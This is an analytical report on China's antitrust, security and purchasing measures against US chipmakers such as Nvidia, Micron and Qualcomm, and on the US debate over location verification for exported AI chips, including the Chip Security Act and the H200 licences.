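*US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAMR had published no final conclusion in its Nvidia case by 3 December 2026. Nvidia has been able to ask SAMR to lift the Mellanox conditions since April 2026, but they bind the company until SAMR formally removes them. SAMR has an obvious reason to keep them while the case is undecided.

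The 2020 approval has since caused Nvidia trouble in Washington as well. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed in a closed-door interview that the company agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States in return for Chinese approval. Moolenaar did not say what the technology was or whether the commitment still applied. Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two secret conditions. In 2020 Akin Gump had mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that earlier negotiations covered keeping the two companies' research separate.

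### Micron: a review that ended in a ban

The case against Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, went much faster. The CAC announced a security review of its products on 31 March 2023, the same day that Japan set out plans to restrict exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. On 21 May, the CAC declared that Micron's products carried serious network security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. G7 leaders ended a summit in Hiroshima that day, at which they had criticised economic coercion.

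Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A month after the decision, Micron told investors that about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Ten percent of its $15.5 billion revenue in the year to August 2023 would be about $1.6 billion. The actual loss is hard to isolate because memory prices slumped severely that year.

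Micron first tried to repair relations with China. In June 2023 it announced that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its packaging plant in Xi'an. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, met China's commerce minister that November, and in December the company settled its long trade-secrets fight with Fujian Jinhua. Its server business in China did not recover, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres there, while still selling memory to Chinese carmakers and phone makers and to two Chinese companies with large data centres abroad.

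Micron's best-documented success in Washington after the review was a CHIPS Act subsidy of up to about $6.2 billion, which the Commerce Department awarded in December 2024. The 2022 law funds chip factories in the United States and bars recipients from significantly expanding advanced production in China for ten years. A company that has lost part of its Chinese market gives up less by accepting that condition, but Micron was already seeking federal support before the review.

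Micron also competes with two state-backed Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, and has warned investors for years about Chinese state investment in the industry. In December 2022, the US government put YMTC on the Entity List, and Congress banned federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from either company, effective December 2027. Micron benefits from such measures and, with its server business in China gone, has less to lose there by asking for more, such as tighter limits on the tools these rivals can buy. But both measures came before the CAC review, so China's ban on Micron may have made the company more willing to ask for controls without being the reason it wants them.

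### Intel, Qualcomm and the analog chipmakers

The Chinese authorities put Intel under pressure without opening a case. On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises, called for a security review of Intel's processors, alleging frequent vulnerabilities and high failure rates. The call warned Intel of a possible review without committing the regulator to one. China accounted for about 27% of Intel's revenue, according to Lim. Intel promised to discuss its products' safety with the authorities, and the CAC announced no review in the following year.

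SAMR opened an investigation into Qualcomm on 10 October 2025 over its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli company whose chips let vehicles exchange safety messages. The deal fell below the usual notification threshold, but SAMR said it had told Qualcomm in March 2024 to seek approval. According to SAMR, Qualcomm replied that it was abandoning the purchase, then completed it in June 2025 without telling the regulator. The law caps the fine for an unnotified deal that does not harm competition at 5 million yuan, around $700,000. The open investigation matters much more to Qualcomm than a fine of that size, because the company sells heavily to Chinese phone makers.

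The third case concerned products that the compute controls do not cover. On 13 September 2025, MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which process signals such as sound, temperature and voltage and are used in cars and factory equipment. The investigation covers companies including Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. The ministry can impose duties if it finds that foreign firms sold goods too cheaply and hurt Chinese producers. Texas Instruments earned roughly a fifth of its revenue from customers based in China, which puts it in a similar position to the firm in the q · L example.

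Unlike an antitrust case, an anti-dumping case has a time limit of one year, which MOFCOM can extend by six months. Unless it drops the analog chip case, MOFCOM must therefore decide by March 2027.

### Merger review

SAMR can stop a merger without refusing it or giving reasons. Merger contracts usually have a final date after which either party may walk away, so a long enough delay can end the deal. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in July 2018 because Chinese approval had not arrived in time, and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. Intel likewise gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract manufacturer, in August 2023 and paid Tower $353 million. Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, had gone to China to lobby for the deal.

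After Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires in December 2018, the White House said Xi was open to approving Qualcomm's NXP deal if the companies proposed it again. Qualcomm said it was too late. If the White House's account is accurate, Xi offered merger approval as part of a trade settlement, but this is only the American version.

Synopsys, a US maker of chip-design software, needed approval from SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, for its $35 billion purchase of the engineering-software company Ansys. In late May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and the Financial Times reported in June that SAMR was delaying its decision. Washington lifted the restriction in early July, and SAMR approved the deal with conditions on 14 July. The order of events suggests that China approved the deal in exchange for the lifting of the restriction, though SAMR might have been nearly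 finished and approved it that month anyway.

A company with a pending merger has a large sum at stake on a known date, so it has a strong reason not to offend Beijing before the decision. SAMR has also made merger reviews harder to predict. Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese antitrust enforcement in 2025, counts two deals that SAMR prohibited and one that it ordered undone. It also finds a greater risk that SAMR will call in small deals in sensitive sectors, as it did with Autotalks. SAMR's conditions for approving deals mostly protect supplies to China, so more companies may have to make promises like Nvidia's, which a later US control could force them to break.

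### The promise to end the probes

On 1 November 2025, two days after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain (Lowenkron 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment.

MOFCOM set out what China was actually doing a few days later. It promised to suspend or remove all the "retaliatory non-tariff countermeasures" that China had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025. Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* (2025) gives the list:

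- China ended its March listings of US companies, under which 15 could not receive dual-use goods and 10 were on the Unreliable Entity List.
- It kept similar listings from April, covering 16 and 11 companies, suspended.
- It stopped enforcing a measure against certain US optical fibres.

The list contains no investigation of a chip firm. The Nvidia case predates 4 March, but the analog and Qualcomm cases fall inside the period it covers. MOFCOM may have left them out because it does not call them countermeasures, and listing them would have admitted that they were. It may also have dealt with some of them separately and quietly. At least one probe, the Nvidia case, was still open thirteen months after the White House announcement.

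### Beijing's account and the evidence

Chinese officials present these cases as ordinary law enforcement. They described the Micron review as a lawful measure that targeted no particular country. Xinhua's report on the Nvidia finding, *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025), said that SAMR had imposed the 2020 conditions out of concern for competition in three markets.

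Some evidence supports SAMR's cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm. Nvidia and Mellanox dominated their markets, and most of the public conditions on their merger resemble those that SAMR has put on other chip mergers. The US Justice Department also subpoenaed Nvidia in 2024 over claims that it made switching to other suppliers harder, and *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the department's years-long antitrust investigation continues. SAMR also punishes Chinese companies for the kind of offence it alleges against Qualcomm. Global Times' *China's market regulator fines $132,616 on Luxshare for Wingtech deal violation* reports that SAMR fined the electronics manufacturer Luxshare for completing a purchase without notifying the agency, and that the fine was reduced because Luxshare had reported itself.

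The timing counts against the official account.

| Case | Date | Nearest earlier step by Washington or an ally | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micron security review | 31 March 2023 | Japan's plans for equipment controls | 0 |
| Call to review Intel | 16 October 2024 | US controls on advanced chipmaking items, 5 September | 41 |
| Nvidia antitrust probe | 9 December 2024 | US controls on memory and tools, 2 December | 7 |
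| Analog anti-dumping case | 13 September 2025 | US Entity List additions, 12 September | 1 |
| Qualcomm–Autotalks probe | 10 October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule, 29 September | 11 |

The United States acts often, so some of these gaps would be short by chance. If it and its allies took ten such steps every two years, the week after each step would together cover about a tenth of the period. The chance that at least three of five randomly timed cases fell in those weeks would be under 1%, or about 5% with twenty steps. This calculation favors the retaliation theory, because these cases became well known partly through their timing, and less prominent cases that followed no US action would be missing from the table.

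The delay before the Nvidia probe is harder to explain as routine. If the offence was selling weaker chips to Chinese customers, Nvidia had been doing so openly since late 2022. SAMR took no public action for two years, then opened a case a week after new US controls. Chinese authorities have also accused Nvidia of failing to supply the Chinese market properly, and have discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips it did supply. A regulator that mainly wanted better chips for Chinese customers would have little reason to do both.

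An investigation can have a sound legal basis and still be retaliation if the government chooses when to use it. The Autotalks case seems to be an example. SAMR says Qualcomm broke a clear rule in June 2025, but the agency announced its investigation in October, when China and the United States were exchanging new trade restrictions. The analog chip case began with a complaint from a Chinese industry association, but MOFCOM had 60 days to accept it and did so on the eve of the Madrid talks.

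### The companies' positions before and after

In July 2023 the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, three of the five targets, jointly lobbied senior Biden administration officials in Washington against further restrictions on sales to China. SAMR opened its case against Nvidia seventeen months later and its case against Qualcomm more than two years later, so the companies' opposition in 2023 cannot have been a response to those cases.

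Two months after the Cyberspace Administration of China ruled against Micron, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly warned that broad and sometimes unilateral restrictions could provoke further retaliation from China. The Micron ban may have influenced this warning, since it gave the association a recent example to cite. The association also argued that restrictions could reduce competitiveness and disrupt supply chains, as its members had argued for years.

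**Nvidia** criticised US policy more loudly after SAMR opened its case. In January 2025 it attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and in May Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure. The diffusion rule and the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 are enough to explain both statements. The licence requirement led to a $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia, more than most of the fines in the table above. The investigation's effect is clearer in Nvidia's statements to Beijing, which stress its commitments and its willingness to answer questions.

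**Intel's** interests changed for reasons unrelated to the Cybersecurity Association. Gelsinger left in December 2024. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, so any position the company now takes on export controls is that of a firm partly owned by the government that writes them.

**Qualcomm** asked Washington for permission to sell phone chips to Huawei as early as 2020, according to the Wall Street Journal. It wanted access to Chinese customers long before SAMR investigated its purchase of Autotalks, and the investigation gives it another reason to want that access.

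**Texas Instruments and Analog Devices** are the best test of whether a Chinese case can create a new opponent of chip controls, because they had no stake in AI chip sales. They want the anti-dumping investigation to end, and they can ask for that without mentioning chip controls. The White House said China's promises included ending anti-dumping cases, so Washington had taken up the firms' grievance as a trade matter.

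Only Micron appears to have changed course, and it moved towards Beijing before it retreated from China. It invested in Xi'an and settled with Fujian Jinhua within eight months of the CAC's decision, but got no visible reward in the server market. Other companies could reasonably conclude that concessions to Beijing do not restore lost business.

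## The Chinese summons over backdoors and the dispute about chip tracking

The antitrust cases seem to have done little to change what the targeted firms asked of Washington. China's summons of Nvidia on 31 July 2025 was about a much narrower issue. The CAC, China's internet regulator, objected to a proposal in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported AI chips. The episode is therefore a good test of whether Beijing can change a firm's position on one specific control.

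### The proposal to verify where chips are

An export licence covers a sale, but the seller often can't tell where a chip goes afterwards. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. The fund, an advocacy group, supports location verification, which is technology that lets a chip or its software show where the chip is.

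Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before export. Licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

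In the bill's second stage, Commerce would have worked with the Defense Department to study additional mechanisms within a year, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A remote shut-off would fit that description. Commerce could then have made the mechanisms it had studied compulsory.

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a House version the same month. In July 2025 the White House endorsed the general idea in its AI Action Plan, directing officials to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features".

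The sponsors argued in the bill's preamble that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. But in May 2025, days after Cotton introduced the bill, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited those shipments. Chipmakers then had less reason to accept tracking in exchange for easier exports.

### How a location check works

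The method that the bill's supporters discuss most measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go out and back, so a chip that answers within t milliseconds is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

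A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply may mean only that the network is congested. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise an ordinary computer left in Singapore could answer for a chip that had gone to Shenzhen.

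The CAIS Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. It argues that chipmakers could add the check through a software update, since modern AI chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer.

A location check only requires the chip to respond to a query, whereas a remote shut-off requires it to stop working when it receives an outside command. The check also reveals nothing about the model a customer is training.

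### What the CAC alleged

The summons came two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more in China. US and Chinese officials had also held trade talks in Stockholm days before the summons (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translated the CAC's notice, which said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. In support, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials.

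Neither point shows that the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Congress had not passed the bill, and a company can know how to build a function without putting it in a product. The bill probably wouldn't have covered the H20, because it applied to chips in the export classification for the most advanced processors, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below that classification's thresholds. A check that a chip has not reached China would also have little use in a chip sold there lawfully.

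The immediate legal risk to Nvidia was small. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the maximum fine for a company under the provisions Geopolitechs thought relevant was 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The larger threat was a formal review like the one that led Micron to lose its server business. Geopolitechs thought a review would remain likely if Washington kept pushing location verification and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator. Nvidia could then lose Chinese sales over a bill that it had not written and the US government had not adopted.

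### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, and its chief security officer, David Reber, replied at greater length in early August. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that Nvidia's chips had none of these things and should never have them. He argued that a built-in control that worked without the user's consent would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who discovered it could use it, and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

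Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave the government a way to decrypt what users sent, and researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system. Reber distinguished such hardware from optional software that the user controls, such as a "find my phone" feature. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

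Reber's post also criticised "pundits and policymakers" who wanted built-in controls, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quoted a report describing the post as aimed pointedly at US lawmakers. Nvidia could use the same post to defend itself in China and campaign against a mandate at home.

### Does the argument apply to tracking?

Reber's security argument is strongest against a shut-off, because an attacker who stole the means to trigger one could disable data centres around the world. Subverting a location check would mostly let an attacker learn roughly where chips were or hide where they had gone. The Clipper Chip is a weak precedent for a location check because the government designed it to read private messages.

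Nvidia had reason to fear more than a location check in August 2025, because the bill then called for studying ways to modify chips. Its sponsors later revised it, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes new text under which the bill may not be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Reber's objection to shut-offs is much weaker against that version.

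His argument about trust depends less on the engineering. A foreign customer who can't inspect Nvidia's software has to take the company's word that a location tool does nothing else, and may reason that a government that can require one function could later require another. A statutory ban on kill switches gives such a customer limited reassurance, because Congress can repeal it. But Nvidia already sends customers software updates, so a buyer who expects Washington to abuse those updates has reason to worry even without the bill.

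User control also has a drawback that Reber did not discuss. A smuggler will not install an optional tracker, or will switch it off. Such a tool can help an honest data centre count its chips, but it can detect diversion only if someone requires its use and investigates the chips that stop reporting.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia introduced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in late 2025, within months of the summons. It helps customers manage their chips and can estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with servers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, reported that customers did not by default have to share the location with Nvidia or the US government. The software fitted Reber's distinction because it was optional and the user controlled it.

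In early November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment in its previously optional chip-verification tool compulsory for South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted to be its official partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. On 30 November it announced that it would require the tool of all "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning companies that mainly rent out AI computing, which would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audited them. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

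Customers still consent by agreeing to Nvidia's terms, but they can no longer refuse the requirement and remain in good standing. It doesn't cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Which government moved Nvidia

Pressure from Washington explains the timing much better. By November 2026, US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, over the alleged diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Lawmakers were also asking about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejected the allegation, and the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

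Senior House Republicans asked Huang for a briefing the same week that news of the South-East Asian requirement appeared. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reported that the wider requirement came one day before his closed interview with three House committees. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang cited Fleet Intelligence as a technology that helps "detect and prevent chip smuggling", Global Times (2026) reported.

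Fear of the CAC does not appear to have governed Nvidia's conduct after July 2025. The company introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, at about the time Trump opened H200 sales to China, when it had good reason to avoid upsetting Chinese regulators. Beijing may have influenced the tool's design, because software that customers control is easier to defend against a charge of backdoors, but customers elsewhere would have preferred that design too.

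Beijing had also weakened its own threat. Within two weeks of the summons, news emerged that Chinese authorities had been urging companies to avoid the H20, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. In the earlier model, b, the chance that Beijing allows the sales, had fallen close to zero, so a tracking requirement could hardly reduce it further. Nvidia could still lose its sales of less advanced chips in the region, which made it $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. But that risk was small compared with the new laws and investigations it faced at home.

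### Would chipmakers oppose verification anyway?

The events of summer 2025 offer some support for the view that Beijing is to blame for the industry's resistance. Nvidia had just regained permission to sell the H20 when the CAC cited the tracking proposal in its first public complaint about the chip. That gave Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose the proposal, even if implementing it would cost almost nothing. The complaint could also spread distrust outside China, since other governments may wonder whether Washington could track or disable the chips in their data centres.

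Chipmakers might have resisted tracking even without the summons, because they earn the same from a chip wherever it ends up. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing companies of turning "a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Verification would also cost them money, require them to report on their own customers, and embarrass them when chips went missing. Trade associations argued that the technology was untested, that some data centres have no outside connection, and that tracking would make US firms less competitive. Of these objections, only the one about competitiveness might depend on what Beijing does.

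Public and private statements about chip tracking also differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

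Concern about Beijing's reaction may explain this reticence. The CAC had cited the maturity of Nvidia's tracking technology as evidence against the company, so saying publicly that tracking was easy would have helped the regulator's case. A simpler explanation is that a lobby opposing a mandate as unworkable doesn't want its largest member to say it would work. Both could be true, but the second would apply even if the CAC had never acted.

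The summons came only twelve weeks after the Senate bill, too soon to establish what position Nvidia would otherwise have settled on. More plausibly, chipmakers already had enough reason to resist a mandate, and the summons gave Nvidia more to lose and a better public argument. By warning about damage to trust in American technology, a company can claim to be defending a national interest, whereas complaints about compliance costs sound self-interested.

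### The bill in December 2026

Sponsors softened the bill as it moved through Congress. A version filed in August 2025 gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days (House Rules Committee 2025). The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 allowed several ways to comply, including on-site audits and timed signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, though she offers no direct evidence and claims no legal expertise. She also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrived.

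The committee voted a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The sponsor's office reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government described a voice vote.

Senators then put the bill into their version of the annual defence act, alongside the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. By 11 November 2026 the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three in the final package.

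Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants the military money too much to refuse to sign (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

As Eastland describes the measure, Commerce would have to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia might be able to comply using software it already requires some customers to use, so it has more to gain by influencing the details than by fighting the law. A chipmaker that still feared Beijing's reaction would press Commerce to accept inventory checks instead of signals from the chip itself.

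## Chinese limits on buying the chips Washington allows

Beijing's purchase guidance hurt H20 sales more than the CAC's summons of Nvidia in July 2025, which did not ban anyone from buying the chip. Beijing later followed the guidance with firmer measures against two more Nvidia chips that US rules allowed. The more powerful of the two, the H200, reached Chinese customers in small numbers only in the summer of 2026, though President Trump had permitted the sales in December 2025. These limits have cost Nvidia far more than the undecided antitrust case, but they are harder to classify as retaliation because Beijing tightened them while Washington was loosening its own controls.

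### How Beijing stops a licensed chip

Chinese officials start with the buyers they control most directly. In August 2025 they pressed Chinese companies, especially those tied to the government, to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). A state-owned firm gets its managers and much of its money from the state, so an official may be able to deter a purchase just by asking why the firm needs a foreign chip.

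China's big internet platforms are private, but they need official permission for much of what they do, from running a cloud service to releasing a chatbot. Officials can summon them, ask them to justify a chip order, or tell them to cancel it.

Customs officers check for chips that distributors and smaller firms import despite Beijing's limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Beijing had stepped up inspections for Nvidia chips at major ports. These inspections can also catch smuggled chips that Washington bars from China, so Chinese customs may at times enforce US policy as well as Beijing's.

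Beijing moved to approving H200 imports case by case, and officials can limit both how many chips a company buys and how it uses them. This lets Beijing admit a few thousand chips for a company that badly needs them while keeping the general barrier to imports.

The November 2025 guidance on state-funded data centres reserves part of the market for Chinese chips. Reuters reported at the time that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Those data centres would stay closed to Nvidia and AMD even if Beijing approved every H200 import.

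### The H20 after Washington reopened sales

In Beijing in July 2025, Jensen Huang announced that Washington would again allow Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China. He had good reason to expect orders. The H20 outperformed most of what Chinese factories could make in volume, and Chinese developers preferred CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explained.

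That same week Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Lutnick was defending the reopening against American critics, but by describing Chinese dependence as the purpose of the sale, he also gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse the chip. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting, and that this helped prompt the August guidance against the H20.

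Meanwhile, in August, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the China-only chips in return for permission to sell them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement was legally doubtful, and Nvidia warned investors that any such payment might expose it to litigation. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said on 27 August that the government had stated an "expectation" of the money but had not published a rule. Duffy (2025), in *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales as it awaits guidelines*, reported that Kress said the lack of a rule was preventing Nvidia from restarting sales.

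In the summer of 2025, both governments were holding up Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Kress thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the following quarter if the obstacles cleared. Nvidia had reportedly already stopped making them because of China's opposition, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). A year later, Nvidia no longer mentioned the missing framework when it explained the lost sales. It told investors that Washington had granted H20 licences from August 2025, but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and Nvidia had been unable to sell its H20 inventory. Before that, it had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China.

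The two governments' roles are easier to separate in the case of the RTX Pro 6000D, because US licence terms can't explain its lost sales. Nvidia had designed the chip, another China-only model, to stay below the US limits, so it needed no licence and Washington asked for no share of the revenue. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Chinese regulators had reportedly concluded that domestic processors now matched the chips Nvidia could sell in China.

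### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump offered China the H200. The chip is about six times as powerful as the H20, and Chinese officials held emergency meetings that month on whether to let it in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Nvidia told customers it hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, if Beijing agreed.

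Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s, as relayed in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Buyers would pay 25% more for about six times the performance, or nearly five times as much computing per yuan.

The US rule followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if the exporter met security requirements. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Federal Register text (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). AMD's chip is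 just under the processing limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the two products it meant to allow.

Several conditions came with the licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists them:

- An exporter may send China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to US customers for use at home.
- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
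- A third party must test the chips in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.

The testing requirement brings the Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, where the 25% import tariff applies. The Constitution bars taxes on exports but not on imports, so collecting the money this way avoids the most obvious objection to the 15% arrangement.

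Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. On a chip priced at $27,000, the tariff would be up to $6,750. If the H200 earns Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75%, the company would still keep about half the price as gross profit. The tariff therefore makes Chinese sales less profitable but still worth pursuing, and it cannot explain why Chinese companies bought so few chips.

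Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs had told its agents the H200 was not permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had conditionally approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. The approved chips did not arrive. Chinese companies told Nvidia they could not complete their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

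By the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that each could buy up to 75,000 H200s, but that Nvidia had delivered none. On the flight home, Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said any movement was now up to China. A week after the summit, Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

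### Limited deliveries from the summer of 2026

In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that officials meant the chips for training AI models and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

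Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia likewise said it had made only a "fraction" of the shipments its licences allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge over the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

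The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the next quarter, which ended on 25 October. This is consistent with the August filing, which described a period when Beijing was only beginning to admit the chips, and "restricted" did not mean that it admitted none. The sales made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

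Nvidia did not say how much of its Chinese Hopper revenue came from the H200. If all $2.4 billion came from H200s sold at $27,000 each, it would represent about 89,000 chips. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, so five such companies would account for more than half of that total. Other chips entered through intermediaries.

About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in November pending Beijing's approval of large imports, according to two of Reuters' sources. At $27,000 each they would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia can have counted at most a small part of them in its sales for the quarter. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

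### Approvals, orders and deliveries

People on every side of the Washington debate cite chip counts, but they often mean different things by them. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on applications to ship Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

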